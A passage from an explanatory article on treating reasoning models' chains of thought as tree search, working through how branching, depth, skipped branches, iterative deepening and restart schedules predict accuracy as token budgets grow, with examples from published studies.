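# What idealized search predicts about reasoning accuracy as token budgets grow

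## What does it mean to treat written reasoning as a search?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Like any language model, it reads and produces text in tokens, which may be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. One hundred tokens of English make about 75 words, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

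People first got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train models to produce them, often with reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the kind of text that ended in correct answers, so nobody has to supply the intermediate steps. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers pay for these tokens but cannot read them, so an outsider trying to learn what the tokens do may know only how many there were and how often the answer was right.

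The token budget is the number of tokens a system may produce or process on one problem before it must answer. If the written steps amount to a search, we should be able to use the number of options at each step, the number of steps to the solution and the reliability of whatever checks the work to predict how accuracy depends on that budget.

### The parts of a search problem

Take a puzzle. Start with the number 1. Each step either adds 3 or doubles. Reach 11 in exactly three steps. The possibilities form a tree:

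- Start: 1
- After one step: 4 (by adding) or 2 (by doubling)
- After two steps: 7 or 8 from the 4, and 5 or 4 from the 2
- After three steps: 10 or 14 from the 7, 11 or 16 from the 8, 8 or 10 from the 5, and 7 or 8 from the second 4

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) gives the standard vocabulary. The tree consists of nodes, including a start node. A goal test is a yes-or-no function on nodes, here "is this 11, after three steps?". A solution is a path from the start node to a node that passes the test. The branching factor, b, is the number of possible next steps at each node, and the depth, d, is the number of steps from the start to a solution. The puzzle has b = 2 and d = 3. A tree with constant branching has bⁿ nodes at n steps from the start, so this one has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes. Only one of its eight endpoints is the goal.

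A node is the whole partial solution ("add 3, then double"), not just its latest line. Two different sequences of steps in the puzzle reach the number 4, so the tree has two nodes for it. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) avoids the common phrase "intermediate reasoning step" because people use it to mean a single unit of reasoning, a partial solution or a node.

Someone who always tries adding first, and steps back after a failure, might write: 1 + 3 = 4; 4 + 3 = 7; 7 + 3 = 10, no; 7 × 2 = 14, no; back to 4; 4 × 2 = 8; 8 + 3 = 11, yes. That search visits seven nodes, counting the start, while one that always tries doubling first visits twelve. Both are systematic, meaning that they visit every branch they have not ruled out, and none twice. The first is shorter only because its order happens to reach the answer sooner.

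### The hypothesis

The finished solution to the puzzle is three lines long: 1 + 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8, 8 + 3 = 11. It leaves out the 10 and the 14. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) built a theory of reasoning models on that omission.

For routine problems, they argue, a textbook solution also records how to find it. A student who follows the usual algebra steps reaches the answer, and so does a model that has learned to imitate them. For hard problems, they argue, the written solution leaves out how it was found. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it hits another. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that led nowhere. The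 solution starts by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and it is hard to see why until one knows how the argument ends. A model that writes from left to right would need to have worked out the whole approach before writing its first sentence.

Xiang and colleagues write the process that really produces such a solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the steps of the polished solution, a is the answer, and the z's are the exploration that came before. Training text mostly has the s's and leaves out the z's. They call the sequence of z's a Meta Chain-of-Thought and propose that, for hard problems, it is largely a search, with candidate steps, evaluations of them and returns to earlier points. In the puzzle, the z's are the seven-node transcript and the s's are the three lines. The hypothesis, then, is that a reasoning model's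 long chain of thought is a search laid out in text, dead ends included, one node after another. The paper calls this "internalizing" search, because the search moves from a separate program into the model's own output. From the reader's side the same text externalises it.

Xiang and colleagues' evidence from real models is suggestive at best. OpenAI's o1 models used about as many tokens as human-written solutions on the easiest problems of a competition-mathematics benchmark, and far more on harder ones. This fits a search that grows with difficulty, but it would also fit other explanations, such as longer solutions with more checking. Xiang and colleagues also read traces from several models on one mathematics problem. In o1's trace they marked abrupt changes of direction, returns to earlier points and repeated steps, much like those in a trace they had made by running a tree search and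 writing out its steps in sequence. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking instead solved the problem and then started again from scratch. They conjecture that o1's training included examples of search, but do not claim that it performs tree search when it answers.

Other papers are more doubtful about treating written reasoning as a search. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) argues that the length of a trace need not reflect computation adapted to the problem. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds that models playing four-in-a-row search less deeply than people do.

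### Search inside the text and search around it

Tree of Thoughts, a method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is clearly a search, because ordinary software keeps the tree. The software prompts the model for several candidate next steps and for a rating of each resulting partial solution, then drops the poor ones and expands the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 using arithmetic. The model proposes three steps at each level and labels each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". One solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Anyone can inspect the list of open branches in the program's memory, whereas with a single chain of thought, the tree is a reader's interpretation of the text.

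Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sort the ways of spending extra tokens by where the tokens go:

- One long chain. There is only ever one unfinished text, which the model extends or revises.
- Many complete attempts. The model finishes several answers separately, and some rule, such as a vote, then picks one.
- Search over partial solutions. A controller scores unfinished texts and decides which of them to continue.

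According to the externalised-search hypothesis, the tokens inside a single long chain of thought carry out a search over partial solutions. Hariri and colleagues' classification does not address this, since a chain that backtracks in words is still only one unfinished text. Outside software can delete a failed branch, whereas a failed branch in a chain of thought stays in the model's context as it continues. Xiang and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the model can refer back to everything it has already tried.

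### Idealizations and an exchange rate

Deriving a curve from this picture takes four simplifying assumptions, none of them quite true of text.

Idealized search assumes that every node has the same branching factor, which is true of the puzzle but not of language. The number of possible next sentences is enormous, many of them paraphrase each other, and some points in an argument leave far fewer sensible options than others.

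Every node uses the same number of tokens. The running example sets this at 50, or about 37 words, enough for a sentence or two of working. At that rate, 100,000 tokens cover 2,000 nodes, the puzzle's full tree would take 750 tokens, and a chain of 30,000 tokens would cover 600 nodes. The figure of 50 is a convention that depends on how one divides the text into nodes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing systems treat anything from a short segment to an entire solution as a node, and that smaller nodes allow more flexible guidance but require more branching and computation. The choice of node size also changes the branching factor, b, and the depth. Grouping the steps of a binary tree in pairs, for example, raises b from 2 to 4 and halves the depth, while the number of endpoints stays the same.

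The idealized search has one goal. If a real mathematics problem has several valid derivations, a search will tend to finish sooner than the one-goal formulas predict.

Idealized search assumes that attempts at a problem fail independently. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, that is about 65%. Suppose instead that the model either understands the question, with probability 0.1, and always gets it right, or misreads it the same way every time. A single attempt still succeeds with probability 0.1, but ten attempts succeed no more often than one. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, so assuming independence gives an optimistic estimate.

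*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Those totals include tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes, so dividing them by 50 would overstate the number of nodes, perhaps by a lot.

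### Coverage, accuracy and the shape of a curve

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. Accuracy is the probability that the submitted answer is correct, so it also depends on which attempt the system submits. The system chooses using a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a step or an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model, or the model itself.

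The gap between coverage and the accuracy of selected answers can be very wide. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of answers picked by voting or by a learned scoring model improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model produced correct answers that the selection methods mostly failed to pick. Anyone comparing a predicted curve with a measured one therefore has to know which quantity each describes.

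A per-problem curve gives the probability of answering one problem correctly at each token budget. A benchmark curve averages the per-problem curves over a set of test problems, and published plots nearly always show this average. The average can have a different shape from the curves behind it. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model's accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at 1,000 tokens on one and at 100,000 tokens on the other. Between those budgets, the benchmark curve stays at 50%, a value that neither per-problem curve takes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same kind of mismatch in real data, where the average followed a different mathematical law from the individual problems.

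Plots of this kind usually put the budget on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes up as much room as 10,000 to 100,000. One reason is that budgets span a wide range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its work on token budgets, reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. On a linear axis that ended at 100 million tokens, everything below a million would fit into the first hundredth.

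Search theory gives a second reason to use a logarithmic axis. Each extra level of depth multiplies the size of the tree by about b, so each level takes up roughly the same width on the axis. The choice of 50 tokens per node also matters little on this axis. At 200 tokens per node, the same search needs four times the budget, which shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, provided every node uses the same number of tokens.

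Measured curves take three broad shapes on a logarithmic token axis. A log-linear gain is a straight rising line, with accuracy up by the same number of percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold. Each equal gain therefore takes more tokens than the last. If going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens adds ten points for 90,000 extra tokens, the next ten points take 900,000 more. Xiang and colleagues report a log-linear gain for a small model trained on written-out searches of number puzzles. On a plateau, more tokens bring no further improvement, as AISI saw for every model it tested on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. In a decline, accuracy is lower at a larger budget than at a smaller one, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer runs hurt performance. Some scoring methods cannot show a decline, because the evaluator tells the model when an answer is right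 and stops there, so a solved problem stays solved.

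## How does accuracy grow when a search has no guidance?

A search is unguided when nothing indicates which of the b options at a node is more likely to lead to the goal. The solver can recognise the goal on reaching it (for now, we assume it does so without error), but it cannot tell whether an unfinished path leads there. Few real problems offer so little information, but this case gives a baseline for how much computation a search needs. If a reasoning model needs less, it must have some knowledge of where to look.

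### One pass through the whole tree

Call the nodes at the bottom of the tree, d steps from the start, its leaves. There are b^d of them, and exactly one is the goal. Counting every level, the tree has

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

nodes. With three options per step and a goal eight steps down, that makes 6,561 leaves and 9,841 nodes. At 50 tokens per node, the whole tree takes about 492,000 tokens to write out.

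Depth-first search steps back after each failure to the last node with an untried option, as in the number puzzle. If it tries the options at each node in random order, the goal is equally likely to be the first leaf it reaches, the last, or any in between, so the chance of success after k different leaves is k/b^d. Neighbouring leaves share most of their path, so the search writes about one and a half nodes per leaf, and the chance of success also grows almost exactly in proportion to tokens. It is 50% at 246,000 tokens, half the budget, and 100% at the full 492,000.

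The accuracy curve for a breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next, ends at the same point. But the search writes 3,280 nodes before it reaches its first leaf, so accuracy stays at zero for the first 164,000 tokens and then climbs more steeply.

### Starting afresh each time

The other unguided strategy keeps no record at all. It picks an option at random at each step, checks the leaf it arrives at, and starts again from the question. One attempt succeeds with probability b^−d, which is 1 in 6,561 here, so the formula for independent attempts gives N of them a chance of

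1 − (1 − b^−d)^N.

Each attempt uses eight nodes, or 400 tokens. The budget that guarantees success for the systematic search allows 1,230 attempts, which together have only about a 17% chance of success.

Nearly all of that gap comes from rewriting the opening steps that attempts share. An attempt that differs from an earlier one only in its last step still writes all eight nodes, where the depth-first search would write one. If all 1,230 attempts had landed on different leaves, they would have covered 18.7% of the tree, so repeated leaves reduce coverage by less than two percentage points. Repetition matters more later, when most attempts land on leaves already visited. After 6,561 attempts, as many as there are leaves, the chance of having hit the goal is only 63%. Reaching 99% takes about 12 million tokens, roughly 25 times what the depth-first search needs to guarantee finding it.

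| Token budget | Systematic depth-first search | Independent random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,920 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 49,200 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 492,000 | 100% | 17% |
| 4.92 million | 100% | 85% |
| 49.2 million | 100% | over 99.99% |

Accuracy does not grow log-linearly with the token budget for either systematic search or random attempts. With the budget on a logarithmic axis, the curve for systematic search stays almost flat and then rises steeply, gaining 90 of its 100 percentage points in the last tenfold increase. The curve for random attempts is a stretched S. A benchmark curve can look much straighter than either because its problems differ in size.

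Independent attempts do have practical advantages, since they can run at the same time and don't require tracking which branches are finished. A chain of thought that doesn't reliably track its finished branches would move from the first column towards the second.

### What a tenfold budget buys

With b options per step, the number of tokens needed to search the full tree to depth d grows in proportion to b^d. Multiplying the token budget by ten therefore lets the search go x levels deeper, where b^x = 10, or x = 1/log₁₀(b). That is 3.3 more levels with two options per step, 2.1 with three, and exactly one with ten.

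| Depth | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,550 tokens | 6,050 tokens | 556,000 tokens |
| 8 | 25,600 tokens | 492,000 tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
| 12 | 410,000 tokens | 39.9 million tokens | 56 trillion tokens |

Even 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's study, would finish a tree of only twelve three-way choices or six ten-way choices.

With a fixed budget, each extra level of depth divides the chance of success by about b. With 492,000 tokens and b = 3, a systematic search always solves a problem of depth 8, solves one of depth 9 a third of the time, and solves one of depth 11 less than 4% of the time. A model that searched this way would look reliable up to some depth but would almost always fail on problems three levels deeper.

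These figures assume that the solver knows d. When it doesn't, it can use iterative deepening, which searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Korf (1985) showed in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that this method is asymptotically optimal in time and space for trees that grow exponentially.

### Searches that skip branches

So far we have assumed that the systematic search never overlooks an option. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) asked what happens when it sometimes does. They called such a solver a wanderer and argued that all current reasoning models are wanderers.

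Their model is a binary tree of depth d with m goals among its leaves. The solver has as many steps as it wants, but at each node it may leave out a branch and everything below it. Let q be the chance that it does not skip a branch it needs. It can reach a given goal only if every branch on the way there survives, which has probability q multiplied by itself once for each branch at risk. Lu and colleagues put that number at d − 1. The chance of missing one goal is then 1 − q^(d−1), the chance of missing all m is that quantity to the power m, and the chance of finding at least one is

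1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

The formula doesn't quite match the paper's description. The paper describes d decisions, which would make the exponent d. It also describes a solver that omits "one of the two child nodes" with probability 1 − q. If the solver picked the omitted child at random, it would lose the needed one only half as often as the formula implies. Defining q as the chance of keeping a needed branch, as above, fixes this second mismatch. The first changes the result for a single goal by only 2% when q is 0.98.

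With q = 0.98 and no limit on tokens, success depends on depth like this:

| Depth | One goal | Ten goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 14% | 77% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 17% |

The right-hand column shows the case that worried Lu and colleagues. With ten goals, success stays above 99.5% up to depth 44. A benchmark of shallower problems would therefore make the solver look nearly perfect and give no sign that its success collapses at greater depths.

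That long safe stretch depends on treating the ten goals as independent, but goals in a tree share branches. If the paths to ten goals at depth 100 share 95 of their 99 risky branches, skipping any one of those 95 loses all ten goals. The chance of success is then at most 0.98^95, or about 15%, while the formula gives 77%. If the solver skips each branch independently, sharing can only lower the chance of success below what the formula predicts. Ten solutions to a mathematics problem that all begin with the same unusual idea would behave much more like one goal than like ten.

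A second assumption works in the opposite direction: an "unlimited budget" here means one pass of unlimited length, in which a skipped branch stays skipped. If the skips were random slips, a solver with tokens to spare could start over and would probably miss different branches the next time. Ten independent passes at one goal succeed exactly as often as one pass at ten independent goals, so at depth 50, ten passes would raise the success rate from 37% to 99%. Success has a real ceiling only if the same skips recur, as when the model never considers a particular idea however many times it tries.

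When accuracy is plotted against token budget, skipping branches has little visible effect at first. In the running example, a search that keeps each branch with probability 0.98 visits about 5,600 of the 6,561 leaves and stops after about 423,000 tokens, having found the goal 85% of the time. Until then, its curve nearly matches that of the perfect search, because skipping a branch saves tokens in about the same proportion as it lowers the chance of finding the goal. The curves separate only near the end, where the skipping search levels off. For a single problem, this model therefore predicts a plateau below 100%, at a height that falls exponentially with depth.

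q may not be the same at every depth. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured accuracy on puzzles in which a model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of items into another. GPT-4o, now an old model and not trained for long reasoning, solved 78% of puzzles that need 10 moves, 34% of those that need 30, and under 10% of those that need more than 50. A constant q fitted to the 10-move result would give a slower decline, to 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50.

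Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of an error starts at a base rate and rises by a fixed amount with each step. With their estimated increase of 0.1 percentage points per step, and a base rate of 1.9% chosen to match the result at 10 moves, their formula gives an accuracy of 35% at 30 moves and 11% at 50. These figures are close to the measured results, partly because the increase was estimated from the same kind of accuracy curve. The formula describes mistakes in tracking the arrangement rather than overlooked options, but both break a path in the same way. If skipping options also becomes more common as the text grows longer, accuracy will fall faster with depth than Lu and colleagues' formula predicts.

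### What Lu and colleagues found in the traces

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues looked for wandering in the output of six models, from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3. They chose eight tasks with known procedures: counting a symbol in a sequence, finding the maximum in a sliding window, counting islands on a grid, computing the edit distance between two strings, clustering points, factorising integers, listing the distinct orderings of a list with repeated items, and the 24 Game. They told the models to report each step in a fixed notation so a program could compare the steps with a correct run.

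They sorted the errors into eight kinds, in three classes:

- Invalid exploration: going outside the problem, skipping a necessary part of it, or backtracking to the wrong place.
- Unnecessary exploration: returning to a state already explored, or looping without end.
- Evaluation errors: working from out-of-date information, miscalculating, or giving a conclusion that doesn't match the steps before it.

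Each kind comes with an example. One model, counting the letter h in an 80-character string, continued to a nonexistent 95th character and reported five instead of four. In the 24 Game, one model repeated the same loop 90 times until its tokens ran out. Another miscounted a list of 30 numbers as 29 at the start, so it never looked at the last window. This last case is a skip, but it hardly resembles the formula's independent 2% risk at every node, because one early mistake determined what the model left out.

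The examples show that these errors happen, but not how often. Lu and colleagues report counts for only one task, listing distinct orderings, where they measured the share of all valid orderings that each model produced. As the number of orderings grew, this share eventually fell for all six models, and sooner for the smaller models.

This fits the skipped-branch model, which predicts that the average share of goals found will shrink as q^(d−1), but it isn't a clean test. The formula assumes unlimited tokens, while the three open models in the study had at most 32,768, or about 33 per ordering on a list of 1,000 orderings. The prompts also asked for the formal trace in the final answer, after free-form thinking, so the model may have either never reached a missing ordering or left it out of the write-up. Lu and colleagues saw this kind of omission in the 24 Game, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried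 many combinations but listed only a few when asked for a full history.

Their definition of "systematic" also makes the verdict harsher, because it requires the trace to contain a goal. A perfectly ordered search that ran out of tokens one leaf before reaching a goal would count as wandering.

### Newer audits

More recent studies have counted some of what Lu and colleagues only illustrated. The largest set of counts comes from *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turns thousands of traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into trees. A second model labels each step (as a derivation, an assumption, a rejection and so on), and ordinary software then builds the tree and checks at every node whether a correct solution is still reachable. The tasks are logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems.

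The trees branch unevenly, and their shape varies by task. A logic-grid trace is typically one long chain of deductions that splits at a few assumptions. A 24 Game trace is a set of short attempts from the same starting point, and planning traces rarely branch at all.

Li and colleagues found plenty of repetition, but it used few tokens. Deriving a result again, rechecking it without cause and continuing from an idea already rejected each took up around 1% of all tokens. When the model wrongly rejected a good branch, it rarely went back, and the detour took up a median of 37.5% of the trace. Yet traces containing a false rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task.

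In Lu and colleagues' formula, skipping a needed branch saves tokens but loses the answer. In these traces, it mostly wastes tokens, and the model still reaches the answer. This is probably because the problems can be solved in more than one way, since even a logic grid with a single solution allows many orders of deduction. For problems like these, modeling the search as a tree with one path to the goal underestimates both accuracy and token use.

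Human experts confirmed 78% of the steps the software flagged in the class that includes false rejections, but only 32% of those it flagged as giving up too early on a line of thought. The figures for abandoned branches are therefore much less reliable. Li and colleagues also tuned the labelling to the Qwen3 family, and the results may not carry over to larger or newer models. Within that family, false rejections were rarer in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but abandoned branches were not.

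Some problems leave no other route to the answer once a search wrongly rejects a correct possibility. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on written-out backtracking searches for puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. A conventional search program solves 71% of these puzzles. The trained model solved at most 7%, across eleven ways of writing out the search. Its arithmetic was right on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions to keep or drop a possibility were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one trace, it worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, and on the same line concluded that nothing matched. Even at 57%, it would make five correct decisions in a row only 6% of the time. When Patel gave the model the key to the symbols, which made search unnecessary, its score on the same puzzles rose from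 3% to 57%.

Studies of board games show additional search effort going more into breadth than depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* covers 9,696 four-in-a-row traces from 14 models, whose average lookahead ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves. The board has 36 cells, so searching even three moves exhaustively from an empty board would take over 44,000 nodes, or 2.2 million tokens at 50 tokens per node. The models looked about as far ahead as an exhaustive search could, even though they considered only a few candidate moves and ignored the rest. Models that considered more candidates won more often, while looking further ahead made no measurable difference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern during reinforcement learning, with the search trees in the traces growing wider while their maximum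 depth stayed roughly flat.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with unguided search. It tested models, including some from 2026, on life-and-death problems from the game of Go, in which the solver must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. It also ran the same problems through a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations without any learned knowledge of the game, and KataGo, whose search is guided by a neural network. On the hardest of three levels, with no list of moves to choose from, the unguided program found the right first move 1% of the time, Kimi-K2.5 4.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 19% and KataGo 42%. On the easiest level, Gemini beat KataGo by 65% to 49%.

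Bai and colleagues conclude that most language models behave much more like the unguided program than like KataGo. Their measure of search efficiency, which rewards spending effort on the right first move and trying it early, supports this. On the hardest level, the unguided program scored 13, Kimi 10 and KataGo 42. But Kimi was more accurate than the unguided program with about four hundred times fewer nodes. The unguided program built trees of about 11,000 nodes to reach 1% accuracy, while Kimi's traces contained about 27. This suggests that Kimi's search has some guidance, even if most of its effort then goes to the wrong place.

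Kimi used about 32,000 tokens on those 27 nodes, or roughly 1,200 per node. It presumably used much of that text to read the board and judge positions. At that rate, the tree of 9,841 nodes would take nearly 12 million tokens instead of 492,000.

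## What does it cost not to know how deep the solution lies?

A solver usually has to start before it knows how many steps the solution takes. If it sets its depth limit too low, it searches a whole tree that doesn't contain the goal, and if it sets the limit too high, it may search levels it didn't need. With three options per step and a goal at depth 8, a limit of 10 instead of 8 makes the tree nine times as large, bringing it to 88,573 nodes, or 4.4 million tokens.

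### Deepening one level at a time

Iterative deepening removes the need to guess the solution's depth by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each pass is a depth-first search that restarts from the question and keeps nothing from earlier passes, so the solver rewrites the shallow nodes every time.

Restarting the search at each new depth limit wastes less than it seems to, because most of a tree's nodes are near the bottom. With b = 3 and the goal at depth 8, the passes visit up to 4, 13, 40, 121, 364, 1,093, 3,280 and 9,841 nodes. Including an initial look at the start node, the total is at most 14,757, compared with at most 9,841 for a solver that knew the depth. In tokens, that is about 738,000 instead of 492,000.

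Each pass is about b times as large as the one before, so the total is roughly

full tree × (1 + 1/b + 1/b² + …) = full tree × b/(b − 1).

For b = 3 the factor is 1.5, and the exact ratio in the example is 1.4995. Korf gives the constant as (1 − 1/b)^−2, or 2.25 for b = 3, because he compares the total with only the b^d leaves. No unguided search can improve on this total by more than a constant factor, since the only goal might be at any leaf it didn't examine.

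On a logarithmic axis, a factor of 1.5 is a shift of 0.18 of the distance between successive powers of ten. With two options per step, the factor is 2 and the shift is 0.30. With ten options, the shift is only 0.05. Because the factor is nearly the same at every depth, a curve of depth reached against token budget moves to the right and keeps its shape.

The accuracy curve for a single problem changes a little more. In the example, accuracy stays at zero for the first 246,000 tokens, while the solver searches all the shallower trees. It then climbs to 50% at 492,000 tokens and 100% at 738,000.

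The overhead is large only when the tree hardly branches. With an average of 1.1 options per step, the overhead factor approaches 11 for deep trees, and a solver would do better to keep going than to start over.

### What a text trace has to remember

Korf argued for iterative deepening mainly because it uses less memory. A depth-first search stores only its current path, which is at most d steps long. A breadth-first search must store at least b^(d−1) nodes, because it needs one whole level to generate the next. Korf tested this on 100 random arrangements of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Iterative deepening, combined with an estimate of the remaining distance, solved all 100 in a median of 30 minutes. A*, a standard algorithm that used the same estimate but kept its nodes in memory, ran out of space after about 30,000 nodes and solved none.

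A model reasoning in a chain of thought has to store its memory in the text it writes, and it can read only what fits in its context window. A breadth-first search needs all 2,187 nodes of level seven, or about 109,000 tokens, to write level eight of the example tree. A depth-first search needs only the eight steps of its current path, or 400 tokens, and the model can copy them out again before the earlier copy drops out of the window.

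Depth-first order helps even when the whole trace fits. Two-thirds of the nodes are leaves. Each leaf's parent is at most three nodes back in a depth-first trace, but 109,000 to 328,000 tokens back in a breadth-first trace, among thousands of similar entries.

Depth-first search doesn't keep a record of finished branches, so if two sequences of steps lead to the same position, as with the two routes to 4 in the number puzzle, it searches everything after that position twice. Korf gives an example in which this repetition turns a linear amount of work into an exponential one. A model that can still read its earlier text could detect the repeat and skip it.

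### When the length of a run is random

Many search programs make some choices at random, so two runs on the same problem can take very different amounts of time. How long a run will take isn't known until it ends.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a backtracking program 10,000 times on one puzzle. The program had to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 grid so that each of 11 symbols appeared once in every row and column. When several next moves looked equally good, it picked one at random. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million.

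Running times like these have a heavy tail, which means the chance that a run lasts longer than x falls only as a power of x. The tail can be so heavy that the average running time is infinite. On the grid puzzle, the measured average did not settle as Gomes and colleagues added more runs.

A very long run has probably made a bad choice early on and is now searching a huge subtree with no solution. Restarting lets the program make that choice again. On the grid puzzle, ten runs that each stop after one backtrack would all fail only about 0.1% of the time, and would use ten backtracks instead of 100,000. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* reports a similarly large gain on logic problems. A program that took about a day to solve problems with 500 variables without restarts solved problems with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes with them.

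Restarting only helps if a run becomes less likely to finish soon the longer it has gone on. The unguided depth-first search in the running example becomes more likely to finish soon, because it never visits a leaf twice and each failure makes the next leaf more likely to be the goal. A restart loses that progress. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) found that restarts made every search rule it tested do worse on one family of puzzles, the Market Split Problem.

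A restarting solver also needs a cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on a distribution of running times that it usually doesn't know. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) found a schedule that works without that knowledge. In some fixed unit of time, the runs last

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two failed runs of a given length, the next run is twice that length. This divides the time evenly among the lengths. The fifteen runs above take 32 units in total, eight for each of the four lengths.

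Suppose the unit is 1,000 tokens and the best cutoff is 8,000. After 1,023 runs, the schedule has used 5.12 million tokens, and 127 of the runs have lasted at least 8,000 tokens. Using the best cutoff for every run would have allowed 640 such runs with the same number of tokens. Not knowing the best cutoff therefore multiplies the tokens needed by about five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The slowdown depends on how many different lengths the schedule has to try. Each length is double the last, so that number grows only logarithmically with the time spent. Luby and colleagues proved that the schedule's expected time is at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, where ℓ is the expected time with the best cutoff, and that no schedule can avoid the logarithmic factor for every distribution.

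This guarantee is about average time to a solution. As *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out, it doesn't imply a better chance of success within a fixed budget. If every run needs exactly 8,000 tokens, a single run solves the problem in 8,000, while the schedule takes 32,000.

Reasoning models may get stuck in much the same way. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes 89% of the reasoning errors it studied in four models to early wrong commitments that the traces did not escape. An adaptive restart method improved both accuracy and token use. The 89% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often traces recover from a bad start.

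Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, compared continuing a reasoning trace with restarting on two small models. He cut traces off at various points, sampled several continuations from each, and compared their success rate with that of fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine cases where he could match the totals exactly. But in 11 of the 13 cases he examined, fresh attempts with enough tokens also reached his 75% success threshold, so the main benefit of the existing text was saving tokens.

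I expect that much of that 9–0 result came from his choosing traces whose continuations were already succeeding. A fresh attempt also begins by writing an opening, so the success rates for continuing and starting fresh should be about equal when averaged over all openings.

A solver with many problems can also respond to a failed attempt by moving on to a different problem. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that switching after every failed attempt, and coming back later, solves the most problems for a given number of independent attempts. Suppose half the problems in a large pool have a 50% success rate per attempt and the other half have a 0.1% rate. A solver that finishes each problem before starting the next needs 501 attempts per solution on average. One that moves on after each failure needs about four, as long as untried problems remain. Switching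 doesn't improve the chance of solving any particular problem, so it doesn't change a per-problem curve.

### One long chain or many short ones

Suppose a solver has eight blocks of tokens to use on one problem. It could write one chain of eight blocks, eight chains of one block each, or something in between. If every block has the same chance q of producing the solution, whatever came before it, the split doesn't affect the chance of solving the problem. N chains of K blocks all fail with probability (1 − q)^(NK), which depends only on the total number of blocks, NK.

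Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, get different answers by separating the discovery of a strategy from its execution. In their model, each block has a chance α of turning up a workable strategy, if the chain doesn't have one yet. Let ε(ℓ) be the chance that the chain completes the solution within ℓ blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. One chain of K blocks then succeeds with probability

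s(K) = α ε(K) + α(1 − α) ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1) ε(1).

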